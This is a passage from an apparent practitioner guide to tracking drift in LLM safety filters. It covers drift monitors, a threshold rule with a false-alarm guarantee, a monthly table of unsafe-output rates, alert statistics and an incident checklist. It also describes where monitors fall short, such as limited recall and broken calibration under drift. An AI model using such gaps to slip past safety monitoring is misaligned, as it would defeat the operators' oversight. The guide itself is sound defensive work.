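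These are good results for a monitor that needs no live labels, but the attacks were very large, making up 11.5% of all traffic at the typical first alarm. On a service where one exchange in 10,000 is unsafe, misuse could grow a hundredfold and still be only about 1% of traffic. A simpler monitor of the classifier's scores also detected every attack, at 13.4% of traffic, with no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The probes' main advantage therefore seems to be in repairing the filter. They require access to the classifier's internals, which a customer of a commercial filter won't have. All the drift was simulated on one classifier.

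Some monitors come with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set a threshold for stopping a conversation that becomes unsafe. The operator takes *n* harmless conversations and picks the strictest threshold that satisfies

(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The false-positive rate on future harmless conversations will then average no more than 1%, even though the monitor checks each conversation many times. The guarantee doesn't cover how many unsafe conversations the monitor catches. It caught fewer than 80% in one set of attacks when Llama Guard supplied the scores.

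The guarantee also assumes that future conversations resemble the 999, and drift breaks that assumption. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor therefore can't detect drift by itself. But if reviewers find that it now flags clearly more than 1% of harmless conversations, the operator knows that the calibration data are out of date.

### A tracking record for a small team

A team with one part-time analyst can track a filter in a spreadsheet with one entry per month. Each entry needs the version of every component, the sampling method, the share of traffic that the team couldn't sample, recall and the false-positive rate on the frozen set, the estimated unsafe-output rate with the filter off, and the judge's agreement with the human-labelled anchors. The main part is a table of unsafe-output rates by category. For the May sample in the worked example, it might look like this:

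| Category | Unsafe answers in 5,000 | Rate (95% interval) | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 65 | 1.3% (1.0–1.7%) | 0.9 points |
| Violence | 60 | 1.2% (0.9–1.5%) | 0.8 points |
| Self-harm | 20 | 0.4% (0.2–0.6%) | 0.5 points |
| Weapons | 5 | 0.1% (0.03–0.2%) | 0.2 points |
| All | 150 | 3.0% (2.5–3.5%) | 1.3 points |

The last column depends on the alert rule. A team that compares five rates a month makes 60 comparisons a year, so at the usual 5% significance level it would get about three false alarms a year. If it acts only on differences of more than three standard errors, it should get about one every six years from sampling error alone. The smallest change that this rule will catch 80% of the time is approximately

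3.84 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of answers labelled each month. The weapons rate could triple without setting off an alert. For a category that is both rare and severe, the team should sample risky exchanges more heavily, and have a person read every confirmed case instead of waiting for the rate to move.

The team should compare each month's rates with both the previous month's and a fixed baseline of several months. A rate that rises by 0.3 points a month would never trigger an alert in the first comparison but would eventually trigger one in the second. The second comparison also adds some false alarms. The baseline months also show how much the rate varies when nothing has changed. If that variation is larger than the sampling error, the team should widen the alert limits to match.

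When an alert goes off, the team can work through the likely causes, starting with the cheapest to check:

1. Confirm that the filter was running, that the logs are complete and that the sampling method hasn't changed.
2. Compare the version records for the two periods, including the policy and the software around the judge.
3. Have the current judge re-score the earlier period's answers, and have people read those whose labels changed.
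4. Rerun the frozen set, then run the old and new filters on the same saved exchanges.
5. If the system and the judge are unchanged, read the new misses to find out what users are doing differently.
6. Fix the cause, by rolling back a version, moving the threshold or retraining the filter, and add examples of the new misses to the refreshed test set.
7. Write the cause and the response in the record, and correct any earlier rates that the judge got wrong.

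If the alert concerns a severe harm, the team should tighten the threshold for that category immediately and investigate afterwards. A few days of extra false alarms usually do less damage than a few days of dangerous answers, and the team can loosen the threshold again if it finds that the judge caused the alert.
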